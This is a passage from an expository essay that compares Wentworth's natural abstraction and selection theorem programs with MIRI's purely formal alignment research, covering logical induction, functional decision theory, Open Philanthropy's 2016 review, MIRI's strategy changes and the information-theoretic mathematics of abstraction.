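# Natural Abstractions and Selection Theorems: Did Adding Experiments to Alignment Theory Speed It Up?

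## What the two programs claim and why they wanted experiments

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than their builders. Much of the field works on existing models. Researchers train a model, measure how it behaves and change the training if it behaves badly. Another part of the field is conceptual and concerns what a goal is, what makes something an agent, and how a machine's concepts could correspond to human ones. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses "conceptual alignment research" to mean alignment work that experiments and formal methods cannot check.

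Research of this kind can run for years without any observation that exposes a mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe alignment research as full of "fuzzy tasks". These tasks lack clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them, so mistakes go undetected. The paper is about research done by AI agents, but the criteria are just as unclear when people do it. Mathematics helps only in part, because a proof shows that a conclusion follows from some definitions, but not that the definitions fit what the theorist had in mind.

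Since about 2020, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who came to alignment from problems in biology and economics, has set out two research programs that try to connect conceptual theory to observation. They are based on the natural abstraction hypothesis and selection theorems. Earlier alignment theory, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mostly advanced through definitions, theorems and counterexamples, without measuring real or simulated systems. Wentworth's programs are also mathematical at their core, but they include claims that researchers could check on physical, simulated, evolved or trained systems.

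### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number about the gear, its angle of rotation. Similarly, an engineer can ignore the molecules inside a resistor and work with voltage, current and resistance, because once those quantities are known, the molecular motions add no information about distant parts of the circuit.

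Wentworth's hypothesis is that such cases are the rule: the world allows compact high-level summaries, and a wide range of minds learn roughly the same ones. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
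- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The argument for abstractability is that most detail about a system is lost after many interactions. For example, if balls bounce around a box without losing energy and each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, thirty collisions multiply that uncertainty about a billion times. An observer who started with slightly imprecise measurements soon has no idea where any ball is. But the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, and these are the quantities physicists use in the ideal gas law.

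Some of the three claims could be true while others are false. The world might abstract well while people divide it up in some other way, or people might share concepts only because they share a brain design. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argued that babies must start with strong expectations about which groupings deserve a word. For an image of a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting images into "apple" and "not apple", and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies need only one or two. This is good evidence that humans share such expectations, but much weaker evidence that a machine would have the same ones, since babies also share a nervous system.

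Wentworth's hypothesis does not require every human concept to be natural. He allowed in the interview that people sometimes miss the natural boundaries, and he regards borderline cases, such as the whale that older texts class as a fish, as normal, since concepts are clusters of similar things and clusters have blurred edges. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but also harder to refute. In *Natural Abstractions*, their restatement of the program, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is a specific mathematical account, on which natural abstractions are functions of information that can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. A gear's rotation fits that account well, because any piece of the gear reveals it. Minds could still converge on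 shared concepts even if this account were wrong.

### Selection theorems

A selection theorem is a result of the form "selection pressure X in environments of class Y favours agents with property Z". Selection here covers natural selection, profit and loss in a market, and neural network training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score on an objective.

Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021) includes an example about traders who make a long series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth on each. A result known as the Kelly criterion shows that traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at every bet achieve, with probability 1, the highest long-run growth rate. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. Staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, but a trader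 who does so has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets. A trader who stakes half her wealth each time will have about 3% of it left after 60 heads and 40 tails. The Kelly stake for this coin is a fifth of the trader's wealth, which over the same hundred tosses grows about seven and a half times. The result therefore predicts that, after enough bets, traders who use the Kelly stake will hold most of the money. As Wentworth points out, it does not give a philosophical reason why anyone should want to maximise log wealth.

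He hopes to learn from such results the type signature of an agent, meaning what kinds of mathematical objects its goals, world model and decisions are, and how they fit together. A world model is internal structure from which an agent can predict how its environment responds to its actions. In his program post, *Selection Theorems* (2021), he also asks how that abstract description relates to the cells or circuits in which the agent physically exists. He expected that, at least for some time, most theorems would each settle one small aspect of the type signature.

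### Where the programs meet, and what they offer alignment

The two programs overlap on convergence. Wentworth noted in *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022) that if someone proved that a broad class of neural networks learn natural abstractions, the result would itself be a selection theorem, with "uses natural abstractions" as the property that selection favours. He had already written in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021) that he expected to find theorems showing that evolved agents use natural abstractions, and others showing that these agents' goals refer to natural abstractions in their environment.

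Good performance alone would not prove that a system's internals reflect the structure of the world. A system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally with what looks like pure noise in between. Wentworth raised this case in the AXRP interview, and it is why he looks for the extra structure in solutions that keep working after small changes to a system's parameters or data. He also treats abstraction as mostly about the structure of the world, and the selection theorems he had in mind in the interview as about the inside of the selected system. He deliberately separates the two subjects because the claim that the inside comes to reflect the outside is substantive only if they are distinct.

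Shared concepts appeal to alignment researchers because people could point an AI at them. Humans care about trees and other people, and hardly ever about quantum fields. A simulation of every molecule in a group of humans would contain their values in some sense, but nobody could find those values or use them as a target without knowing which patterns of molecules to look at. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth observed that trained neural networks often hold a concept such as "tree" in a simple, identifiable form. He estimated a 70% or so chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would hold human values in a similarly simple form, but only about a 10% chance that AI would end up aligned by this route in the short term. Developers would still have to train the system on data about what humans want, and such data is always a proxy. The data would have to be good enough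 to lead the system to its existing model of human values, but too poor for it to model the data collection process instead. Wentworth conceded that there might be no data that meets both conditions. Both estimates were his personal judgements and were not based on measurements.

Selection theorems would help explain what kind of system developers are building. Nobody designs the inside of a neural network directly, so whether it contains a world model, goals of its own or an internal search over plans depends on what training favours. Wentworth also saw a practical use in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where researchers have to redo much of their work for every new model. With the right theorem, someone who found a structure in one network could identify the feature of the environment that favoured it, then use that feature to find the matching structure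 in a network of another design. A later reviewer of *Selection Theorems* liked the program because it seemed less likely than other theory to lose its connection to real AI systems, but doubted that "agent" was the right starting point. A large language model after only its initial training does not look much like an agent, so theorems about agents might miss the systems that matter.

### Entropy, mutual information and representations

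Both programs borrow from information theory. The entropy of a quantity measures how uncertain one is about it, in bits. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. A gear that can stop in eight equally likely positions has 3 bits, so three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its position.

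Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If a second gear of the same size meshes with the first, you can tell the first gear's position from the second's, and the two share 3 bits. A sensor that registers only which half of the circle the first gear is in shares 1 bit with it, and an unconnected gear shares 0 bits with it.

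Two thermometers in the same room tend to agree, so a high reading on one is a reason to expect a high reading on the other. But for someone who already knows the true temperature, the first reading doesn't help in guessing the second, because the two thermometers' errors are unrelated. The readings are conditionally independent given the temperature. Temperature here is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in a model that explains the observations but is not observed directly. Wentworth's basic notion of abstraction has the same form, in that the internal details of systems far apart are independent of one another given the right summaries. He acknowledged in the AXRP interview that this probabilistic version fails for mathematical concepts such as a group, which are surely natural.

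The last idea comes from machine learning. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number called its activation. The activations an input produces are the network's internal representation of it. Sometimes a single unit responds to a concept, but often the concept is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of several activations. Suppose two units respond with 0.9 and 0.2 to an oak, 0.8 and 0.1 to a birch, 0.9 and 0.9 to a lamp post, and 0.1 and 0.1 to a cat. Neither unit alone picks out the trees, but the first activation minus the second is 0.7 for both trees and zero for the lamp post and the cat.

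### An empirical claim without instruments

Wentworth regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He wrote in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that abstractability and human-compatibility ultimately need to be tested in the real world. He thought convergence was more a matter for theorems, although researchers would probably need experiments to learn which theorems to look for. But in 2021 he wrote of the hypothesis that "we lack even the tools required to test it".

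Checking whether a simulated system abstracts well requires computing which information about one part of it reaches distant parts. The direct method averages over every possible value of the many variables in between, which no computer can do for a system of realistic size. Checking convergence also requires an efficient way to tell whether a trained network has learned a given abstraction, and none existed. Wentworth was also unsure what the theorems should state, so he proposed a loop in which simulations and trained models would suggest theorems and further experiments would probe the cases that the theorems left out. The eventual product would be what he called an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form. Applied to the real world, it should return things that people recognise. A reader who later reviewed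 the post complained that it left unclear what would count as success or failure. The complaint seems fair, because the post sets no threshold for how low-dimensional a summary must be or how closely it must match a human concept.

Wentworth wanted experiments partly for speed. In the AXRP interview he said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spent ten years on four or five important concepts, and that he wanted to go faster by using "an iterative loop". He gave experiments a smaller role in selection theorems. *Selection Theorems* lists checking existing theorems on real systems among the kinds of work for which he had no great example of his own, and he adds that such a check is most useful when it fails.

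Wentworth did have an example of a familiar kind of system that exposed a flaw in the theory. According to the coherence theorems, an agent that avoids a certain kind of dominated choice, such as a series of trades that only loses it money, behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Financial markets are very hard to extract money from, so a market should have a utility function, but economists had already shown that it need not have one. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap the shares, such as one to one or two to one, can depend on the order of the trades in between, because that order determines whether wealth has gone to people who prefer Apple or to people who prefer Google. The coherence theorems rested on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on how the current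 holdings were reached. Wentworth concluded that theorists should look at real agents and revise the mathematics where it does not fit. However, the economists' result is a theorem about ideal markets, so finding the flaw did not require price data.

### What counts as a check, and as progress

An empirical check is any comparison of a theory with observation, and some checks are much stronger than others. The weakest is an example that motivates the theory, such as the market or the babies. The theorist already knows the facts and shapes the theory to fit them, so it is no surprise that they agree. A trial on a toy system is stronger because the mathematics may fail on a small simulation or a small network, but the experimenter can always choose an easier system. The strongest check is a test that could refute the theory's claim, in which someone states before looking what result they expect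 and which result would count against the claim.

Progress is harder to pin down. Five signs of it are visible to outsiders:

- claims become precise, so that two researchers can agree on what follows from them;
- someone finds errors, and someone corrects them;
- observations confirm or refute predictions;
- other researchers use the results in work of their own;
- methods based on the theory work on real systems.

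A purely formal program can produce precise claims, corrected errors and outside use without studying a real system. Predictions and working methods do require one, so counting only those would favour the hybrids from the start. Working methods also take the longest to arrive because of the theory-practice gap, the work needed to turn a correct theorem into a method that succeeds on real systems. For instance, a theorem about exact independence has to be made to work on a trained network, where nothing is exactly independent of anything else.

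## What the purely formal programs produced

In 2013 MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made technical research its main work. Under its Agent Foundations agenda, it studied how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs, make decisions and reason about itself. MIRI's record is the natural comparison for Wentworth's programs.

### Starting from an ideal reasoner

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the method in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). Researchers imagined designing an aligned AI with something like a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they still did not know how to overcome, even in principle. They then listed the properties a good reasoner should have, and searched for a mathematical object with those properties or a proof that none exists.

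Much of the work used formal logic, although Soares thought that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Logic was the main tool mathematicians already had for reasoning about claims such as "this program outputs 7", and he was happy to replace it when a better tool became available.

MIRI called its aim "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares explained this as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders how 8 plus infinity can still be infinity is confused, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. Students today can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. MIRI wanted to do the same for words like "optimization" and "goal" before anyone built a very powerful AI.

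### Logical induction

The best-known result of this method is about uncertainty in mathematics. Someone who does not know the 87,653rd digit of π might sensibly guess that it has about a 10% chance of being a 7, but standard probability theory does not allow that guess. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, and a mathematical truth is implied by every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". If the digit is a 7, a perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every digit of π, so the reasoner must already know them all.

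*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this impossible standard with one that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and P_n(φ) is the share's price on day n. A slow deductive process publishes theorems. For instance, by day n it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Traders place orders based on the prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

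Suppose a trader buys s_i(φ) shares of φ on day i, with a negative number for a sale. In a possible world W, where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the trader's total gain by day n is

Σ_{i≤n} Σ_φ s_i(φ) · [W(φ) − P_i(φ)].

The trader exploits the market if this total has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This is a weaker form of the no-sure-loss condition behind the coherence theorems, since it protects the reasoner only against traders with limited computing power.

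An example shows how the condition forces good beliefs. Suppose a program prints one number for each input, and for every input the market prices "it prints 0" at 70 cents and "it prints 1" at 60 cents. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and will owe at most $1, because the program cannot print both. Until the deductive process has established this, a world in which both sentences are true still counts as possible, and there the trader would lose 70 cents. A trader willing to risk $7 can therefore hold ten such pairs at a time and open new ones as theorems settle the old. Each pair earns at least 30 cents, so the total profit grows without limit. The condition forbids this, so a logical inductor's prices for the two sentences must come to add up to $1 or less, often long before anyone has run the program on the inputs in question.

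The same reasoning gives the 10% for distant digits of π, provided no efficient method predicts them. If the market kept the price of "the nth digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling it, collecting 20 cents each time and paying out $1 about one time in ten.

Self-referential sentences needed a special rule. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys at any price under 50 cents and sells at any other price leaves the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. The market can then settle near 50 cents.

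The paper lists seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner, some dating back to the 1950s and 1960s. The team designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow, including that the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, that it is well calibrated, and that it expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This is about as close as purely formal work comes to a successful prediction, because the team had not built those ten properties in. It is still weaker evidence than an observation, since people chose the list by intuition. The team also conceded that people could dispute whether a property that holds only in the limit counts.

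The algorithm was too slow to use in practice. It combines more and more traders into one large trader and, each day, searches by brute force for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. For just 100 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10^200 possible price lists, and the number of sentences and traders keeps growing. The guarantees also come with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares did not regard the slowness as a failure at this stage, because earlier formal models of ideal induction could not run on any computer, however large.

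### Decision theory and embedded agency

Functional decision theory came out of a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both average $11,000 and people who take only the closed box average $990,000.

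Evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news, gets the million in Newcomb's problem but fails elsewhere. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, and smoking is harmless. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking because choosing to smoke is evidence of having the gene, even though abstaining doesn't lower the risk of cancer.

Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and selects the output that would lead to the best result, given that the output is the same wherever the function is computed. In Newcomb's problem, an accurate predictor is in effect computing the same function as the agent, so the agent takes only the closed box. The gene in the medical case does not compute that function, so the agent smokes. Soares wrote in his 2016 comments that this line of work had answered whether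 a simple, principled rule could beat causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and evidential decision theory in the medical cases.

The work did not settle how an agent should make the comparison. The agent's decision function has only one actual output, so asking what would happen under a different output is like asking what would follow if a digit of π were different. *Logical Induction* includes sensible answers to such questions among its seventeen properties, but describes its own algorithm's standing on that property as unclear. Defenders of causal decision theory also reject the standard of success. They hold that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and proving a theorem cannot settle whether they are right.

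Embedded agency is MIRI's name for the problems of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. Such a reasoner has no sharp boundary with its environment, is smaller than it, must think about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists a group of these problems that is close to Wentworth's interest in abstraction, including how to model the world at several levels at once and what happens to an agent's goals when a better model no longer contains the objects the goals refer to.

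Some parts of the subject reached definite answers. In game theory, players who learn about one another need starting beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. This is hard to arrange when every player is complex enough to model the rest. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a large class of strategies that meets the condition, and the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* described their paper as resolving a longstanding open problem. Leike was a research associate at the institute, so the description is not neutral. Andrew Critch showed that programs that are not copies of each other can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable.

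The larger questions stayed open. One was tiling, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve its safety-relevant properties. In 2018 Soares reported that he had solved the original version and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Six years later tiling was still the main research program of Abram Demski, a researcher on MIRI's Agent Foundations team.

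### How errors came to light

The clearest documented case began in 2013, when Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Their method had an attractive property that goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman. As a reasoner sees more cases of a general claim hold, and eventually all of them, its belief in the claim should approach certainty. The same year, Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer program could even approximate the proposed probabilities. Their proof covers any system of beliefs that has Gaifman's property, is coherent in a weak sense and avoids extreme confidence without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore gave up Gaifman's property and kept the others. Sawin and Demski needed no experiment to show later researchers which combination of aims to abandon.

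Failed attempts helped too. Before logical induction, MIRI had one method that respected logical relations between sentences and another that learned statistical patterns, such as the frequencies of digits. Soares described neither as particularly compelling on its own, and the simple versions did not fit together. He says trying to combine them led to logical induction, which was much more general. Outside readers corrected smaller mistakes. Soares had claimed that probability theory requires every provable or disprovable statement to have a probability of 0 or 1. One reviewer pointed out that this holds only for distributions that respect logical relations, and Soares accepted the point.

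Proofs were much less help in deciding whether a problem was worth solving. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), three experts assessed a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about software that reasons about its own proofs. A program might need to do this to check that an updated version of itself is safe, but Gödel's theorems prevent a sufficiently rich formal system from proving its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a tower of systems in which each can justify trust in the one below.

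An outside reviewer called the paper an important milestone and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One Open Philanthropy adviser rated it about as promising as other AI safety work. Another thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research, because real AI systems would probably reason by heuristics and never encounter the problem. Soares replied that a heuristic that approximates something that doesn't work probably won't work well either. They could all accept the mathematics and still disagree about its promise as safety research, because they had different expectations of what future AI systems would be like.

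### Open Philanthropy's review

These reviews were part of a larger assessment in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, was deciding whether to support MIRI. MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part in the reviews, and one staff member spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded overall that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". The advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived through deep learning within twenty years.

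Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It said it was uncertain about its assessment, partly because so few people were clearly qualified to make one. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

The verdict is also less decisive than it sounds because the academics did not review the strongest of the five results, logical induction. It was not yet written up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff reviewed it. MIRI (2016) announced the grant on 6 September, and the logical induction paper appeared six days later. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection of results also favoured work by newer staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant of $3.75 million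 over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

### Why MIRI changed course

By then MIRI had begun to move away from purely formal work. Its *2018 Update*, published on 22 November 2018, describes research directions begun the year before, in which staff built software to test their intuitions and tried to shorten the time between attempts. They hoped to find a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand than conventionally trained neural networks, but MIRI kept the technical details secret. Soares wrote that engineers could now speed up the research, whereas previously only an unusual kind of mathematician could. Wentworth later had much the same hope for his own research programs.

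Two years later, on 21 December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame the implementation, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he said that part of the reason for losing hope was that progress had been too slow for the time he thought was left. Formal work continued alongside the project, and the same update presents two new mathematical frameworks as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which do not take the boundary between agent and environment as given, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

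So the project that MIRI called a failure was the one that had added software and experiments. This is weak evidence against the idea that contact with experiment is enough to speed up alignment theory, because outsiders cannot inspect what the team built or tested. Secrecy may also have been part of the problem. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that he thought this slowed it down significantly. He added that some people at MIRI disagreed.

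On 5 January 2024, MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made policy and public communication its priorities because MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, while governments and the public had become more willing to listen. MIRI's newsletter of 14 June announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. It praised the team's work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such research giving significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's end-of-year update, published on 2 December, said that alignment research at MIRI "and in the larger field" had gone far too slowly.

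MIRI's change of strategy was mostly a judgement about deadlines. If powerful AI is a few years away, research that needs decades is a poor bet even when its theorems are correct and important. MIRI applied the same judgement to other groups' experimental work, so its change of strategy does not show that those groups had a faster method. A MIRI employee, replying to a reader of the June newsletter, wrote that the leaders also did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although the employee thought it good that the work existed. Demski lost his job and decided to continue much the same research. He still believed that confusion about basic concepts was what held AI safety back.

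### The record on the five signs of progress

The main strength of MIRI's formal work is precision. Before 2016, "reason well about unproved mathematics" was a list of desired properties, some of them incompatible, and the formal work replaced it with a definition from which people working independently could derive the same consequences. Researchers also found and corrected errors, but only mathematical ones. Their methods were poor at showing when a well-defined problem did not matter for real AI, which was the main worry of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

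The purely formal programs made few predictions that can be scored. Logical induction and functional decision theory describe how an ideal reasoner should behave, so the behaviour of an actual person or neural network cannot refute them. Garrabrant published forecasts in 2018, but they were about how much progress MIRI would make in each research area.

Other researchers took some notice. Leike's collaboration with MIRI produced a conference paper on game theory, and MIRI's *Revisions*, a list of changes to its papers, records that Benjamin Levinstein and Soares edited an article on decision theory for *The Journal of Philosophy*. Publication of this kind shows that specialists found the work competent, but not that they built on it. Open Philanthropy had complained in 2016 about MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia.

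Neither logical induction nor functional decision theory has given developers a method for making a real system safer. This is especially clear for logical induction, because "Logical Induction" both proves that its algorithm works and explains why nobody should expect to use it.

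## The mathematics of natural abstraction

Like logical induction, the theory of natural abstraction consists of definitions and proofs. Wentworth wanted to make his abstraction thermometer computable, so he looked for theorems that would narrow down what it had to search for. He first defined abstractions as the information that reaches distant parts of a system, then as the information that many parts share, and later as natural latents, which combine the two ideas.

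### Information at a distance

In the children's game of Telephone, a message passes down a line of players by whisper and usually comes out garbled. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) applies the same picture to physics. The heat of a toaster, for instance, reaches a distant thermometer only through the layers of air in between. Call the original message M₀ and the nth player's version Mₙ. Each player hears only the player before, so the versions form a Markov chain, in which each version depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Mutual information with the original can then never rise along the chain:

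I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A quantity that never rises and cannot go below zero must approach a limit, so each step far enough along the chain loses almost nothing.

Suppose the message is two random bits, and every player repeats the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The first player's version carries 1.53 bits of information about the original, the fifth player's 1.08 and the tenth player's 1.01. The total approaches 1 bit, all of it from the first bit of the message.

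This holds more generally. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, then someone who hears only Mₙ will reach the same beliefs about the original as someone who hears only Mₙ₊₁:

P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of versions that can occur together. The left side is a function of Mₙ and the right side is a function of Mₙ₊₁. So there is some quantity that both players could work out from their own versions, and they would always get the same answer. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Leon Lang, one of the three authors of *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out an exact version for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023).

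The gas in a box is a chain of this kind, with Mₙ as the position and velocity of every molecule at the nth moment. If the box is sealed, rigid and insulated, the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are the same in every snapshot. Collisions amplify even quantum uncertainty and soon scramble everything else, so these three quantities are all that can be learned from an early snapshot about a much later one. Temperature, density and pressure contain the same information, so physicists can use those instead.

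This list of quantities has to come from physics, not from the theorem. The theorem is also useful only when there is noise. In exact classical mechanics, the positions and velocities at one moment determine those at every other moment, so every detail would survive and the summary would be as long as a full description of the gas.

Lang commented under Wentworth's post that the mathematics seemed ["pretty tautological"](). He said it shows only that the best prediction of M₀ needs nothing beyond P(M₀|Mₙ), and that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. He also noted that the theorem fixes one message and moves the listener further away, so it does not show which facts about a nearby object someone can ignore when predicting many different distant things. Both points seem right, but the theorem was still of practical use to Wentworth, because solving equations to find a deterministic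 constraint is much easier than averaging over every possible state of everything in between.

The constraint may also hold only in the limit. Suppose you cut two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throw the third away, then cut two pieces to match each of the new ones, and keep repeating this. Every cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm. The average length in the first round has an error variance of 1/2, in the second 1/2 + 1/4, and in the third 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8. The sum never exceeds 1, so after any number of rounds the average still gives the original length to within about a millimetre. The averages get closer together with each round but are never exactly equal. *Natural Abstractions* quotes Wentworth's summary of the theorem, which was that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". The strings fit this only loosely, since the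 original length is preserved approximately, without any exact constraint at any stage.

### Redundancy and minimal latents

The Telephone Theorem requires choosing the layers through which information travels, and different choices can give different summaries. In 2022 Wentworth tried to remove the need for this choice. He started from the fact that you can work out a gear's rotation from each of many separate parts, and looked for a general way to identify information repeated in this way.

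His method was resampling. It starts with a system of parts X₁, …, Xₙ whose joint probability distribution is known. Each step picks one part at random and replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the other parts. Over many steps, information that only one part held disappears when that part is resampled, but the other parts can restore information that several parts held. If X⁰ is the starting state and X^∞ is the state after unlimited resampling, the amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰;X^∞). In the gear, resampling erases information about a single atom's vibration but preserves information about the rotation.

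Statisticians call nearly the same procedure Gibbs sampling, and they usually want it to lose information about its starting point as fast as possible. That loss is a problem for the definition. For example, with 1,000 flips of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, any 999 flips give a good estimate of the bias, so the bias looks highly redundant. But each new flip is drawn from a slightly wrong estimate, and the errors build up. The expected gap between the share of heads and one half shrinks by about 63% every 500,000 resamplings, by which time each flip has been replaced about 500 times. Unlimited resampling therefore leaves no information about the starting flips. The definition gives a sensible answer only if the number of parts also grows without limit, and Chan, Lang and Jenner found it unclear in what sense the process converges.

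Exact duplicates cause the opposite problem. If a system contains two copies of every variable, resampling one variable at a time preserves everything, even though no information is stored in more than two places. Resampling several variables at once avoids this but requires choosing how many. Information theorists had already had difficulty defining redundancy for small systems. They listed properties that a measure of it should have, then proved that no measure can have them all. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he did not expect a satisfactory definition to exist for small systems and was interested only in large ones.

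At the end of 2022 Wentworth proposed another definition. A latent mediates between the parts of a system if the parts are independent once the latent is known. A complete description of the system always mediates, but it is useless as a summary. He therefore asked for the minimal latent, a mediator whose information about the system is all contained in every other mediator.

An informal argument connects the two definitions. All the parts except X₁ form a mediator, because once you know them, only X₁ is uncertain. Everything the minimal latent reveals about the system must therefore be available from the other parts, so it is preserved when X₁ is resampled. The same holds for every other part, so the minimal latent is a function of the redundant information. *Natural Abstractions* presents this argument only as a sketch that needs a proof. Wentworth said that he was less confident in these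 definitions than in most of his other claims, and that the first theorem in his original post on redundancy had an incorrect proof sketch and might be false.

The Telephone Theorem was the main foundation of the mathematics for about a year and a half, until Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) proposed a replacement.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, require one latent to have both properties. David Lorell is Wentworth's collaborator. They call a latent Λ natural over the parts X₁, …, Xₙ if it meets two conditions:

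- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another given Λ.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly. The approximate form of redundancy is H(Λ|Xᵢ) ≤ ε, meaning that someone who sees only part i has at most ε bits of uncertainty left about Λ. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

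D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

which measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. Here Q treats the parts as independent given Λ. With two parts the divergence equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information that the parts still share once Λ is known.

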